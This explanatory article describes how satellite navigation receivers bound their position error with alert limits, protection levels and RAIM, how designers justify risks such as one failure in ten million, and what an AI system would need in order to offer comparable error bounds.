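# Could AI outputs carry error bounds and alert limits as satellite navigation does?

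## What does a satellite navigation receiver promise about its position?

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from radio signals that satellites broadcast. The American Global Positioning System (GPS) is the best-known system; Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou work on the same principle. Aircraft use these signals to cross oceans and to descend through cloud towards a runway the crew cannot yet see. For such a descent, the receiver must also compute a bound on how wrong its position could be, and warn the crew within seconds if that bound is too large for the manoeuvre or can no longer be trusted. Engineers call this property integrity.

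AI systems that label images or answer factual questions normally give no error bound with their outputs. Whether they could depends on what a satellite navigation receiver promises, which is more specific than "the position is reliable".

### From distances to a position

Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time the signal left. The receiver measures the signal's travel time and multiplies it by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. That distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere centered on the satellite. A second satellite's sphere intersects the first in a circle, and a third intersects that circle at two points, usually only one of which is near the ground.

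So three satellites ought to do. They don't, because the receiver's clock is a cheap one, and an error of a millionth of a second adds about 300 metres to every distance. The receiver treats its clock error as a fourth unknown and needs a fourth satellite to solve for it. In symbols, the measured distance to satellite i is

ρᵢ = ‖sᵢ − x‖ + c·b + εᵢ

where sᵢ is the satellite's position, x the receiver's (three coordinates), c the speed of light, b the receiver's clock error, and εᵢ everything else that has gone wrong with the measurement.

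Integrity engineering is mostly about that last term. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) lists what contributes to it. The satellite's clock or broadcast orbit may be wrong. Charged particles in the upper atmosphere, the ionosphere, disturb the signal, and the resulting error is about three times as large for a satellite near the horizon as for one overhead. The lower atmosphere, where weather occurs, also causes an error, which is about ten times as large near the horizon as overhead. Signals also bounce off the ground and buildings. These errors all affect the computed position, magnified by an amount that depends on where the satellites are in the sky.

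### Typical errors and rare ones

EGNOS is a satellite-based augmentation system (SBAS), a network of ground stations that checks GPS satellites and sends aircraft corrections, error bounds and warnings through geostationary satellites. The *EGNOS Annual Performance Report 2025* (2026), by ESSP, the company that runs the service, found that errors across the monitoring stations were within 1.0 metre horizontally and 1.7 metres vertically 95% of the time. These figures measure accuracy, which describes the typical error.

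A 95% figure sets no limit on the error during the other 5% of the time. A textbook chapter, *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)*, counts five faults in the clock and orbit data of GPS satellites since 2008. One clock jumped by the equivalent of 20 metres. Two others drifted by about a metre a minute for roughly an hour. In the other two cases, the satellite broadcast a wrong orbit, one off by around 10 metres and the other by over 400 metres.

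Suppose a receiver used data that bad for one hour in a year. That is about 0.01% of the time, and the 95% figure would not budge. For an aircraft low in cloud during that hour, the 95% figure is no help at all. (When these faults occurred in view of WAAS, the American counterpart of EGNOS, it corrected the smaller ones and flagged those too large to correct.)

The chapter's definition of integrity has two parts. There must always be a bound on how large the position error can be, and the system must alert the user within a fixed time if it can no longer assure that bound with the required confidence. The position itself need not be especially accurate. A receiver that is 15 metres off and gives a bound of 30 metres meets the first requirement, but one that is 3 metres off and gives a bound of 2 metres does not.

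### The terms of the promise

The *alert limit* is the largest error an operation can tolerate. Regulators set it in advance for each operation, regardless of the receiver on board. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the limits for civil aviation. ICAO's *Amendment No. 85 to the International Standards and Recommended Practices* (2010) explains where two of its vertical limits for a Category I precision approach come from. In this type of approach, instruments guide the aircraft down to about 200 feet above the runway. ICAO derived the stricter limit, 10 metres, from the performance of the monitors on the instrument landing system, the older radio-beam aid that satellite guidance was meant to match.

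The looser limit, 35 metres, is based instead on obstacle clearance. ICAO's analysis found that an aircraft would still clear the obstacles if its guidance were 35 metres too high or too low all the way down. In limited trials, errors below 15 metres consistently gave acceptable touchdowns, but larger ones could add a good deal to the crew's workload and reduce the safety margin. ICAO therefore wants a safety analysis of the whole system before anyone uses a limit above 10 metres. The limits depend largely on terrain, runways and what pilots can handle, and only partly on the satellites.

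The *protection level* is a bound on the current position error, given as the radius of a circle for horizontal error and a distance up or down for vertical error. The receiver doesn't know the true error, so it computes the bound from the satellites' positions and estimates of how wrong each measurement could be. The true error should exceed the bound no more often than a stated risk allows. Inside GNSS's *Integrity for Aviation* describes getting these estimates from wide networks such as EGNOS, from ground stations at a single airport, or from the receiver itself, which can check surplus satellites against one another (receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM).

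*Integrity risk* is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and no timely alert follows. *Time to alert* is the longest allowed delay between the start of an unsafe condition and the warning from the user's own equipment, so it has to cover every step in between. ICAO sets the numbers by phase of flight:

| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Integrity risk | Time to alert |
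|---|---|---|---|---|
| En-route, oceanic or low-density continental | 7.4 km (4 NM) | none | 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | 5 min |
| En-route and terminal area | 1.85 km (1 NM) | none | 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | 15 s |
| Non-precision approach (no vertical guidance) | 556 m (0.3 NM) | none | 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10 s |
| Approach with vertical guidance (APV-I) | 40 m | 50 m | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach | 10 s |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 35 m to 10 m | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach | 6 s |

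The European Union's 2024 document repeats these figures. One failure in ten million hours is one in about 1,100 years of continuous flight, and 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach is one failure in five million approaches. The risk hardly changes down the table, but the allowed error shrinks from kilometres to tens of metres, and the time allowed for a warning shrinks from minutes to seconds.

*Availability* is the share of time in which aircraft can use the system, which requires the protection level to be below the alert limit. *Continuity* is the probability that a service available at the start of an operation stays available until the end. ICAO asks for availability between 99% and 99.999%. For approaches with vertical guidance, it also asks that the average risk of interruption be no more than 8 in a million in any 15 seconds.

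EGNOS does not meet that continuity figure. The European Union commits to a continuity risk of about 1 in 10,000 per 15 seconds in the core of the service area and up to 5 in 10,000 across most of the rest. Aircraft still fly EGNOS approaches because ICAO's guidance allows a shortfall in continuity if the authorities take precautions, for instance in flight planning. Designers are stricter about integrity, which the *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* chapter describes as a requirement "held above all others".

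### One approach

LPV-200 is the most demanding kind of approach that EGNOS supports. An aircraft can descend in cloud to a decision height of 200 feet, where the crew must either see what they need to land or abandon the approach and climb. The alert limits for this approach are 40 metres horizontally and 35 metres vertically.

Suppose the receiver computes a horizontal protection level of 12 metres and a vertical one of 19 metres (invented but plausible figures). Both are below their alert limits, so the receiver reports that the service is available and the approach continues. The true vertical error might be 1.5 metres, but nobody on board can tell, and the decision does not depend on it.

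The receiver repeats the comparison every time it computes a position. Suppose the ionosphere becomes disturbed, the ground network broadcasts larger error estimates, and the vertical protection level rises to 38 metres. The receiver then declares the service unavailable, even if the true error has not changed, because it can no longer rule out an error beyond 35 metres at the required risk. The crew must use another aid or abandon the approach. The same protection level would be acceptable on an APV-I approach, where the vertical limit is 50 metres, so availability always depends on what the position is being used for.

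A satellite fault can also occur between one comparison and the next, before the protection level reflects it. The six seconds are the time the network has to detect such a fault and get a warning to the cockpit.

Withdrawing the service is a less serious failure than giving a wrong position, but it still has consequences. EGNOS lost its signal altogether on 13 October 2025, and the safety-of-life service did not fully return until 17 October. Those four days, just over 1% of a year, were enough on their own to put the whole service area below the 99% availability target for approaches with vertical guidance. ESSP still recorded no integrity event in 2025.

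### The Stanford diagram

The crew never learn the true error, but a ground station with a precisely surveyed antenna can compute it every second. Engineers plot the true error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis, with one point for each moment, on a chart known in Europe as the Stanford diagram. The bound has failed at any point below the diagonal, where the error exceeds the protection level. A line at the alert limit separates the moments when the service was available from those when it was not.

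Three quantities can fall in six orders. With a vertical alert limit of 35 metres and made-up values for the rest, they look like this:

| True error | Protection level | Receiver's verdict | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 19 m | available | Normal operation |
| 2 m | 38 m | unavailable | Safe, but the crew lose a position that was in fact good |
| 36 m | 38 m | unavailable | The error is over the limit and the receiver has rightly withdrawn the service |
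| 22 m | 19 m | available | Misleading information: the bound has failed, though the error is still tolerable |
| 37 m | 19 m | available | Hazardously misleading information, if no alert comes in time |
| 40 m | 38 m | unavailable | The bound has failed, but the service was already off |

The fifth row is the case that can kill people. A designer can make it rarer by making the protection level larger, but this makes the second-row case more common. Making the protection level smaller has the opposite effect.

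Sources disagree about which rows count as an integrity failure. *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* (Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset, 2006) explains that the general definition of integrity suggests an error beyond the alert limit without a timely warning. The test that ICAO sets for the designer of an augmentation system uses the protection level instead. On the most demanding approaches, the probability that the error stays beyond the protection level for more than 5.2 consecutive seconds must be below 2 × 10⁻⁷ in any approach. This test is more conservative because the protection level lies below the alert limit while the service is available, so any error beyond the alert limit is also beyond the protection level. The test therefore covers every case in the fifth row and also the tolerable ones in the fourth.

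The European GNSS Agency's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2021) uses both meanings. One appendix defines an integrity event as an error that reaches the protection level without a timely alert, and the next defines it as an error that exceeds the alert limit without a timely alert.

Comparing an error with the protection level rather than the alert limit can change how one reads a result. ESSP uses the protection level, and it publishes the highest ratio of error to protection level at each station. A ratio above 1 means that the bound failed. For LPV-200 approaches in 2025, no station exceeded 0.43. For non-precision approaches the highest ratio was 0.89, at Djerba in Tunisia on 1 February. ESSP traced it to a cruder model of the ionosphere, which receivers may fall back on when EGNOS corrections are missing; with EGNOS corrections alone, the ratio was 0.61. The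 Djerba error came close to the protection level but was well below the alert limit of 556 metres.

### What an AI model returns instead

An image classifier returns a label, usually with a score between 0 and 1. A language model returns text. It assigns a probability to each word fragment as it goes, and a user can also ask it how confident it is. These scores can be useful, but a score of 0.97 is not a protection level. It doesn't indicate how far off the answer might be, and normally nobody has decided how large an error is too large. It has no stated limit on how often it may mislead, and if it drops, nothing happens unless somebody has built a system to act on it.

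An AI equivalent of the navigation promise would have to supply five things:

1. A measure of error. Navigation has metres. An AI output needs some quantity that anyone with the right answer in hand could compute, such as the distance in pixels between a predicted runway corner and the real one.
2. A limit on that error, which somebody has to set in advance from the needs of the task, as ICAO did with obstacles and touchdowns.
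3. A bound on the error of the particular output in front of the user, computed without access to the right answer.
4. A risk per unit of use. "Rarely wrong" will not do; the promise needs a number and a denominator, whether that is an hour, an approach or a question.
5. A time to alert: how long the user may go on relying on an output after it has become unsafe to do so.

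## How does a receiver bound an error it cannot see?

A receiver usually has more satellites in view than the four it needs. With exactly four, it can find a position that fits the measurements perfectly even if one measurement is badly wrong. With a fifth, the measured distances may not fit any single position, and the receiver can calculate the size of the mismatch without knowing where it is. In receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), the receiver uses that mismatch to test for faults, then works out how large an error could get past the test.

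### The measurements and the estimate

Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, set out the method as groundwork for bounding the errors of a neural network that locates runways in images. The version they describe is called residual-based RAIM, and it begins by making the problem linear. A measured distance depends on position through a square root, which is awkward to work with. So the receiver starts from a rough position, computes the distances it would expect there, and subtracts them from the measured ones. What remains depends almost linearly on the correction to the rough position. After dividing each measurement by the standard deviation of its noise, the receiver has

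z = Hx + v + f

Here z is the list of n measurements, and x is the list of m unknowns, which for satellite navigation are three coordinates and the clock error. The matrix H has one row per satellite and depends only on where the satellites are in the sky and how noisy each one is. The noise v is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and independent from one measurement to the next, with a standard deviation of 1. The last term, f, lists the fault in each measurement, which is zero for a healthy satellite and can take any value for a faulty one.

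In a smaller example, five instruments each measure an aircraft's height with a noise of 1 metre. Height is the only unknown, so H is a column of five ones. Suppose the true height is 100 metres and the instruments read 100.4, 99.2, 100.9, 99.7 and 100.3.

The receiver picks the x that makes the sum of the squared mismatches as small as possible. This least-squares estimate is

x̂ = H⁺z, where H⁺ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ

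For the five instruments it is simply the average, 100.1 metres. Putting the model for z into this formula gives the error of the estimate:

x̂ − x = H⁺(v + f)

The receiver cannot compute this, because it knows neither v nor f. It can compute the residual, which is the difference between the measurements and what the estimate predicts they should be:

r = z − Hx̂ = (I − HH⁺)(v + f)

Here I is the identity matrix. The right-hand side does not contain the true position, so the residual depends only on noise and faults. In the example, the residuals are 0.3, −0.9, 0.8, −0.4 and 0.2. The length of the residual vector, ‖r‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 1.32.

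### The test and its threshold

If there is no fault, ‖r‖² follows a chi-square distribution with n − m degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of n − m squared Gaussian variables. Fitting the m unknowns uses up m of the original n degrees of freedom. Because the tail of this distribution is known exactly, a designer can choose a tolerable false-alarm rate and look up the threshold τ that fault-free noise exceeds no more often than that. A false alarm takes a good position away from the crew, so the designer derives the rate from the continuity requirement, not the integrity requirement.

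With five instruments, one unknown and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, τ is 5.336. The readings above pass easily.

If a fault adds 8 metres to the third instrument's reading, it reads 108.9, ‖r‖ rises to 8.11, and the receiver raises an alarm. If the fault adds only 4 metres, ‖r‖ is 4.58 and the readings pass, although the average is 0.8 metres higher than it would be without the fault. A threshold low enough to catch this smaller fault would cause about thirty times as many false alarms.

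### Faults that leave no residual

Suppose instead that all five instruments read 10 metres too high. The average is 110.1 metres, but the residuals are unchanged and ‖r‖ is still 1.32. The test passes despite the 10-metre error, and it would also pass with a shared error of 10 kilometres.

The same thing can happen with satellites. Uwineza and Farrell (2023), in *RAIM and Failure Mode Slope*, split any fault into two perpendicular parts. One part lies among the patterns that H can produce. It moves the estimate and adds nothing to the residual. The other part adds to the residual and does not move the estimate at all. If a fault consists entirely of the harmful part, it has the form f = Hd for some displacement d, and the measurements become

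z = H(x + d) + v

Healthy satellites would give an aircraft displaced by d exactly these measurements, so no test of them can distinguish the two cases.

If f can be anything, d can be arbitrarily large and the protection level is infinite. Redundant measurements therefore cannot bound the error unless the designer also assumes something about which faults can occur.

Some of these assumptions are geometric. Uwineza and Farrell show that with n measurements and m unknowns, if more than n − m measurements are faulty at once, some combination of errors will leave no residual. In some geometries, this can happen with fewer faulty measurements. In their example with five measurements and four unknowns, a fault of any size in any one of three measurements is undetectable.

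### A list of faults, each with a probability

Designers therefore list fault hypotheses. Each one specifies a set of measurements that might be faulty together, without assuming a size for the fault. Each also has a prior probability, which for satellites comes from operating records. Unlisted faults still count against the risk budget, so their total probability has to be small.

Suppose each of the five instruments has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being faulty at any given reading, and the budget allows the error to exceed the protection level without an alarm in one reading in ten million (10⁻⁷). The probability that exactly one instrument is faulty is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 500 times the budget, so single faults must go on the list. The probability that two or more are faulty at once is about 10⁻⁹, so leaving those cases off the list uses only 1% of the budget.

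The designer can leave pairs of faults off the list only if single faults are rare enough. If each instrument were faulty once in 10,000 readings, the probability of two faults together would be about 10⁻⁷, which is the whole budget. The designer would then have to add pairs to the list or have no bound at all.

The calculation also assumes that the instruments fail independently. A common cause that shifts all five readings by the same amount leaves no residual, so adding it to the list would not help. The designer has to show by some other means that its probability is well below 10⁻⁷.

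### From the list to a protection level

The next step is to divide the budget. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues give half to ordinary noise and half to faults, a baseline they adopt for want of good fault statistics. They then share the fault half among the hypotheses in proportion to their probabilities. As a result, every fault on the list has the same permitted probability of escaping the test:

P(missed) = (budget for faults) / (total probability of the listed faults)

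For the five instruments this is 5 × 10⁻⁸ divided by 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 1,000. The test can miss that large a share of faults because faults are already rare.

The first part of the bound covers noise. The receiver multiplies the standard deviation of its estimate, σ, by k = 5.451, so that Gaussian noise has a probability of only 5 × 10⁻⁸ of exceeding kσ in either direction.

For faults, the receiver has to know how much position error can hide behind a given amount of residual. The ratio between them is the failure-mode slope:

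g = |error that the fault causes in the estimate| / ‖residual that the fault causes‖

Doubling a fault doubles both the position error and the residual, so the slope does not depend on the fault's size. It depends on which measurements are faulty and where the satellites are. In an example with six satellites, Uwineza and Farrell find horizontal slopes from 0.28 to 2.14. A 1 metre fault in satellite 4 moves the position by 0.73 metres, compared with 0.59 metres for satellite 1. But the fault in satellite 4 also leaves about twice as much residual, so satellite 1 has the steeper slope and is more dangerous. The receiver uses ḡ, the steepest slope of any fault on the list.

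It then needs to know how large a fault's residual can be before the test is almost certain to catch it. The threshold itself is too low an answer, because noise can cancel part of what the fault contributes. With five instruments, the test misses a fault whose own residual is exactly τ more than a third of the time. The receiver therefore finds a larger value, λ̄, at which the probability of a miss has fallen to the permitted level. (This comes from the non-central chi-square distribution, which describes ‖r‖² when a fault is present.)

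The protection level is the sum of a fault term and a noise term:

PL = ḡλ̄ + kσ

The sum is enough for any single fault. If the fault's residual is larger than λ̄, the test misses it at most once in 1,000 times, which the budget already allows for. If the residual is smaller than λ̄, the fault may well go undetected, but it moves the estimate by at most ḡλ̄. The error can then exceed the protection level only if noise adds more than kσ.

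### Five instruments, then four

A fault of b metres in one instrument moves the average of five readings by b/5. It leaves a residual of 4b/5 on that instrument and −b/5 on each of the others, so the vector of residuals has length b√(4/5). The slope is the shift in the average divided by this length, which is 1/√20 for five instruments and 1/√(n(n − 1)) for n. The standard deviation of the average is 1/√n metres.

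| | Five instruments | Four instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 4 | 3 |
| Threshold τ | 5.336 | 5.089 |
| Permitted probability of a miss | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 800 |
| Largest residual to allow for, λ̄ | 8.200 | 7.956 |
| Slope ḡ | 0.2236 | 0.2887 |
| Fault term ḡλ̄ | 1.83 m | 2.30 m |
| Noise term kσ | 2.44 m | 2.73 m |
| Protection level | 4.27 m | 5.02 m |

Suppose the alert limit is 4.5 metres and the service is available with five instruments. Switching off a healthy one raises the protection level above the limit. The receiver must then declare the service unavailable, even if the other four agree to the centimetre.

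The protection level doesn't depend on the readings, so close agreement among them doesn't make it smaller. The readings determine only whether the test passes. The protection level depends on the number and arrangement of the instruments, their noise, their fault probabilities and the risk budget, so anyone can compute it before the instruments are switched on.

The average of five such readings is within 0.88 metres of the truth 95% of the time, so the protection level is nearly five times the usual accuracy figure. If faults were impossible and the whole budget went to noise, a protection level of 2.38 metres would be enough. The remaining 1.9 metres or so is needed to cover faults that affect one reading in 20,000.

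The bound depends heavily on the number of instruments. With only two, the same calculation gives 9.0 metres. With one, it gives no finite bound, because there is no second reading to compare. How the designer divides the budget between noise and faults matters much less. Giving nine-tenths to either raises the five-instrument bound by less than 10 centimetres.

### When a ground network supplies the error bounds

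An SBAS such as EGNOS instead uses ground stations with precisely surveyed antennas. Because each station's position is known, the station can compare a satellite's measured distance with the true one, and a satellite fault can't be mistaken for a movement of the station.

The chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* describes how WAAS, the American system, uses measurements from its 38 stations to compute error bounds for receivers. For each satellite, it broadcasts a bound on the remaining clock and orbit error. A monitor sets this bound to the smallest of fourteen permitted values that keeps the probability of an undetected fault low enough, or marks the satellite as unusable if none does. WAAS also broadcasts bounds on the ionospheric error for a grid of points 5 degrees apart, and the receiver interpolates between them.

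WAAS computes its clock and orbit corrections with a large, very accurate filter, which is so complex that nobody has analysed all the ways it could fail. Its designers therefore treat the filter as untrusted, despite its excellent record, and use a much simpler monitor to compute the error bounds.

For each satellite, the receiver adds up four variances:

σᵢ² = σ²(clock and orbit) + σ²(ionosphere) + σ²(lower atmosphere) + σ²(receiver noise and reflections)

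It then combines them with the satellite geometry:

P = (GᵀWG)⁻¹

The matrix G describes the directions to the satellites, much as H did before, and W has the values 1/σᵢ² along its diagonal. The result, P, contains the variances of the position estimate to the east (p₁₁), to the north (p₂₂) and upwards (p₃₃), as well as how the errors are correlated. The protection levels for an approach are

VPL = 5.33 √p₃₃

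HPL = 6.0 √( (p₁₁ + p₂₂)/2 + √( ((p₁₁ − p₂₂)/2)² + p₁₂² ) )

The long expression is the standard deviation in the worst horizontal direction. The multipliers also come from dividing a risk budget. The formula's designers started from a risk of 10⁻⁷ per approach, half of ICAO's figure, and gave 98% of it to vertical error and 2% to horizontal error. Gaussian noise exceeds 5.33 standard deviations with probability 9.8 × 10⁻⁸, the vertical share, and 6.0 with probability 2 × 10⁻⁹, the horizontal share. With a vertical alert limit of 35 metres, the service is available while √p₃₃ is below about 6.6 metres.

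These formulas contain no slope or fault term. If a ground network guaranteed the five height instruments in the same way, with a standard deviation of 1 metre each, the bound would be 2.4 metres with five instruments and 2.7 metres with four. Both are under the 4.5 metre limit, so losing one instrument would no longer matter. In practice the broadcast standard deviations would have to be larger than the ordinary noise, because they must also allow for faults too small for the network to detect. Even at 1.6 metres each, the bound with four instruments would stay under the limit.

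The bound then depends entirely on the broadcast values. Walter, Enge and Hansen derived the vertical formula in *A Proposed Integrity Equation for WAAS MOPS* and tested it against two alternatives on 10,000 simulated satellite geometries. Adding up the worst case for every satellite gave a safe bound, but it was about twice as large as necessary. Squaring and adding the individual error bounds gave a bound that was too small. Their formula, which uses variances, came closest to the true error and erred on the large side.

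They then repeated the simulation with errors whose true spread ranged from 0.5 to 1.25 times the value sent to the receiver. The variance formula now failed to bound the error in some cases, even though most of the values it used were too cautious. Walter and colleagues conclude that the network must broadcast an upper bound on each variance, not its best estimate.

Their test on real data showed a second limit. At four monitoring stations, over more than a million measurements, the vertical error never reached 4.5 times the computed standard deviation. At some other stations the errors did exceed the bound, because the receivers had locked on to the satellite signals incorrectly. The stations' own RAIM detected this local fault, which a distant network cannot detect. An aircraft using SBAS therefore still needs its own check for faults in its receiver or surroundings.

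### Several constellations and several faults

Berz (2026), in *Advanced RAIM*, calls the simplest form of RAIM an essential component of most air transport operations today. However, it has been used only for horizontal guidance. According to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, it also relies on fixed assumptions about how well GPS performs and how often its satellites fail.

Advanced RAIM (ARAIM) uses several constellations together. The receiver still does its own checking, but a ground system sends it fault rates for each constellation, which give the probabilities for its list of faults. The ground system can revise these rates as a new constellation matures. *Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues, 2012) describes the attraction as vertical guidance anywhere in the world with less ground equipment than SBAS needs.

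The list of faults also has to be longer than in early versions of RAIM, which allowed for one faulty satellite at a time. That assumption is harder to defend with dozens of satellites in view, some from newer systems. It also leaves out faults shared by a whole constellation. GPS has never broadcast bad clock and orbit data for several satellites at once, but GLONASS has. To a receiver that uses only the affected constellation, such a fault could look like a real change of position. Adding a second constellation lets the receiver compare the two.

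*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to road vehicles. It lists a fault in each satellite, a fault in each constellation, and every pair of these faults. The part of the budget for unlisted faults covers three or more at once.

The bound grows as the receiver allows for more simultaneous faults. In Uwineza and Farrell's six-satellite example, the worst slope is 2.1 for one fault, 6.8 for two and infinite for three. The worst pair combines the satellites with the steepest and shallowest individual slopes, rather than the two steepest, so a designer has to check every combination. Adding satellites lowers the worst slope for any given number of faults.

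Advanced RAIM usually replaces the single residual test with solution separation. For each fault on its list, the receiver recomputes its position without the suspect satellites and checks how far the answer moves. If the third height instrument has a 5 metre fault, for example, the average of all five readings is 101.1 metres, and the average without it is 99.9. The receiver compares that 1.2 metre gap with a threshold. If the gap is small, the full solution can't be much further from the truth than the reduced one, whose only error is noise if the listed fault is the real one. *Solution separation versus residual-based RAIM* (Joerger, Chan and Pervan, 2014) derives both methods from the same definitions of integrity and continuity risk.

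Hu and colleagues tested their version in two road experiments. Whenever the system declared a protection level valid, the error stayed within that level, though it reached 96% of the bound in the worst case. Errors at neighbouring moments were strongly correlated, so a long recording contained far fewer independent trials than measurements. Hu and colleagues regard the result as a consistency check, not a validation of the risk budget.

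## What justifies a claim of one failure in ten million?

A designer can put a risk of 10⁻⁷ into the protection-level formulas without any evidence that the real system meets it. It would take an extremely long record of failure-free operation to show that the risk is this small, and regulators want evidence before the first aircraft relies on the system.

### Counting clean trials

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening:

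(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is about p = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Drug safety specialists use it to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. With 1,500 patients and no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500.

A bound of 10⁻⁷ takes 30 million clean trials. A single failure along the way raises the number to about 47 million.

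*Integrity for Non-Aviation Users*, by Pullen, Walter and Enge, gives 150 seconds as the length of a precision approach. At that length, one failure in ten million approaches is one failure in 47.5 years of non-stop approaches. Thirty million approaches would take one receiver about 143 years. Using several receivers would shorten the time, but thirty receivers under the same satellites and ionosphere do not provide thirty independent trials.

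### Why testing falls short for software

Satellite navigation depends heavily on software. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing could establish a failure rate this low for software. They start from the fact that programs do not wear out. A program gives either a right or a wrong answer to a given input, so the randomness comes from which inputs it receives.

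The target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

One possible shortcut is to measure how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

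Another shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three teams separately write versions of the same program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on only about 3 inputs in 10¹². But people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

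More testing can't establish that two versions fail independently at the very low failure rates that matter, though it can show that they don't. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in ten million hours, which is a thousand times as often as independence would imply. A hundred years of testing would have only about an 8% chance of revealing even one joint failure.

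Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that run slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their target takes 1.3 years. Many AI systems are closer to this case than to a flight computer, since testers can run a classifier on 30 million stored images without waiting for 30 million flights. But someone has to know the right answer for every image, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking answers often takes much longer than producing them.

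Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at a wider range of evidence, including good engineering practice. Even when combined, this evidence often supported only a level of reliability several orders of magnitude short of what real systems required. They thought society in such cases had to choose between using the systems with limited confidence, not using them, and accepting a lower requirement.

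### The replies

Some engineers agree that nobody can demonstrate such figures, and conclude that certification should not ask for a demonstration. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes aerospace practice in similar terms, treating 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour as a target for the safety argument, not a measured result. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini objected to the use of their work to argue against requiring a demonstration, because following recommended practices doesn't show that the finished system is reliable enough.

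They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, although other writers often credited them with one. By 2011, faster computers had made very large simulated tests possible. With enough tests, the main doubts are whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, but unlikely to be practical in all.

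Engineers can also use what they already know about a system before the test begins. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. Of all the probability distributions that fit this belief, the method uses the one least favourable to the system, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains.

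Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁸, and wants 95% confidence that it is at most 10⁻⁷. The least favourable distribution puts 90% of the probability at exactly 10⁻⁸ and the other 10% just above 10⁻⁷. After n clean trials, the odds in favour of the claim are

(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(n(10⁻⁷ − 10⁻⁸))

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, after about 8.3 million trials instead of 30 million. All of the reduction comes from the initial 90%, and the assessor needs separate evidence for that.

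The trials also have to be run and recorded in the right way. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that they count only if the tester uses the same version of the software, so an AI developer who retrains a model has to start the trials again. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, adapt the method to trials that may not be independent by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study logs that record failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. They find that even assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

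The reply most relevant to navigation is a design that pairs a complicated channel with a second one simple enough that engineers might get it completely right. If the first fails once in 10,000 demands, and the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault, multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁷. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* calls this calculation "pure arithmetic". Justifying the 1 in 1,000 is the difficult part, but it is a far more modest claim than 10⁻⁷.

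### The safety case for WAAS

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced this problem with WAAS. It began a 60-day acceptance test in December 1999 but stopped it early. Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that WAAS had lost its signal for 100 minutes and that its integrity monitor had raised too many false alarms. WAAS met its accuracy target, with errors averaging 3.5 metres against a target of 7.6. But the FAA could not prove that the system would catch errors in the GPS signals, according to Nextgov's *FAA system on GAO's radar screen* (2000).

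In early 2000 the FAA convened the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel, with members from government, industry and Stanford University. The FAA also set up a separate board to review the panel's work, as the Transportation Department's inspector general had recommended (DOT OIG, 2000). Over two years the panel changed several parts of the design that could not be shown to have the required integrity. WAAS entered service in mid-2003.

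Walter, Enge and DeCleene write in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (2012) that the original case was weakest in its threat models. A threat model describes what can go wrong, how large the resulting error can be and how likely it is. The panel's list includes satellite clocks, the ionosphere, badly surveyed antennas and faults in WAAS itself. The designers must show that the system keeps each threat within its share of the 10⁻⁷ failure probability.

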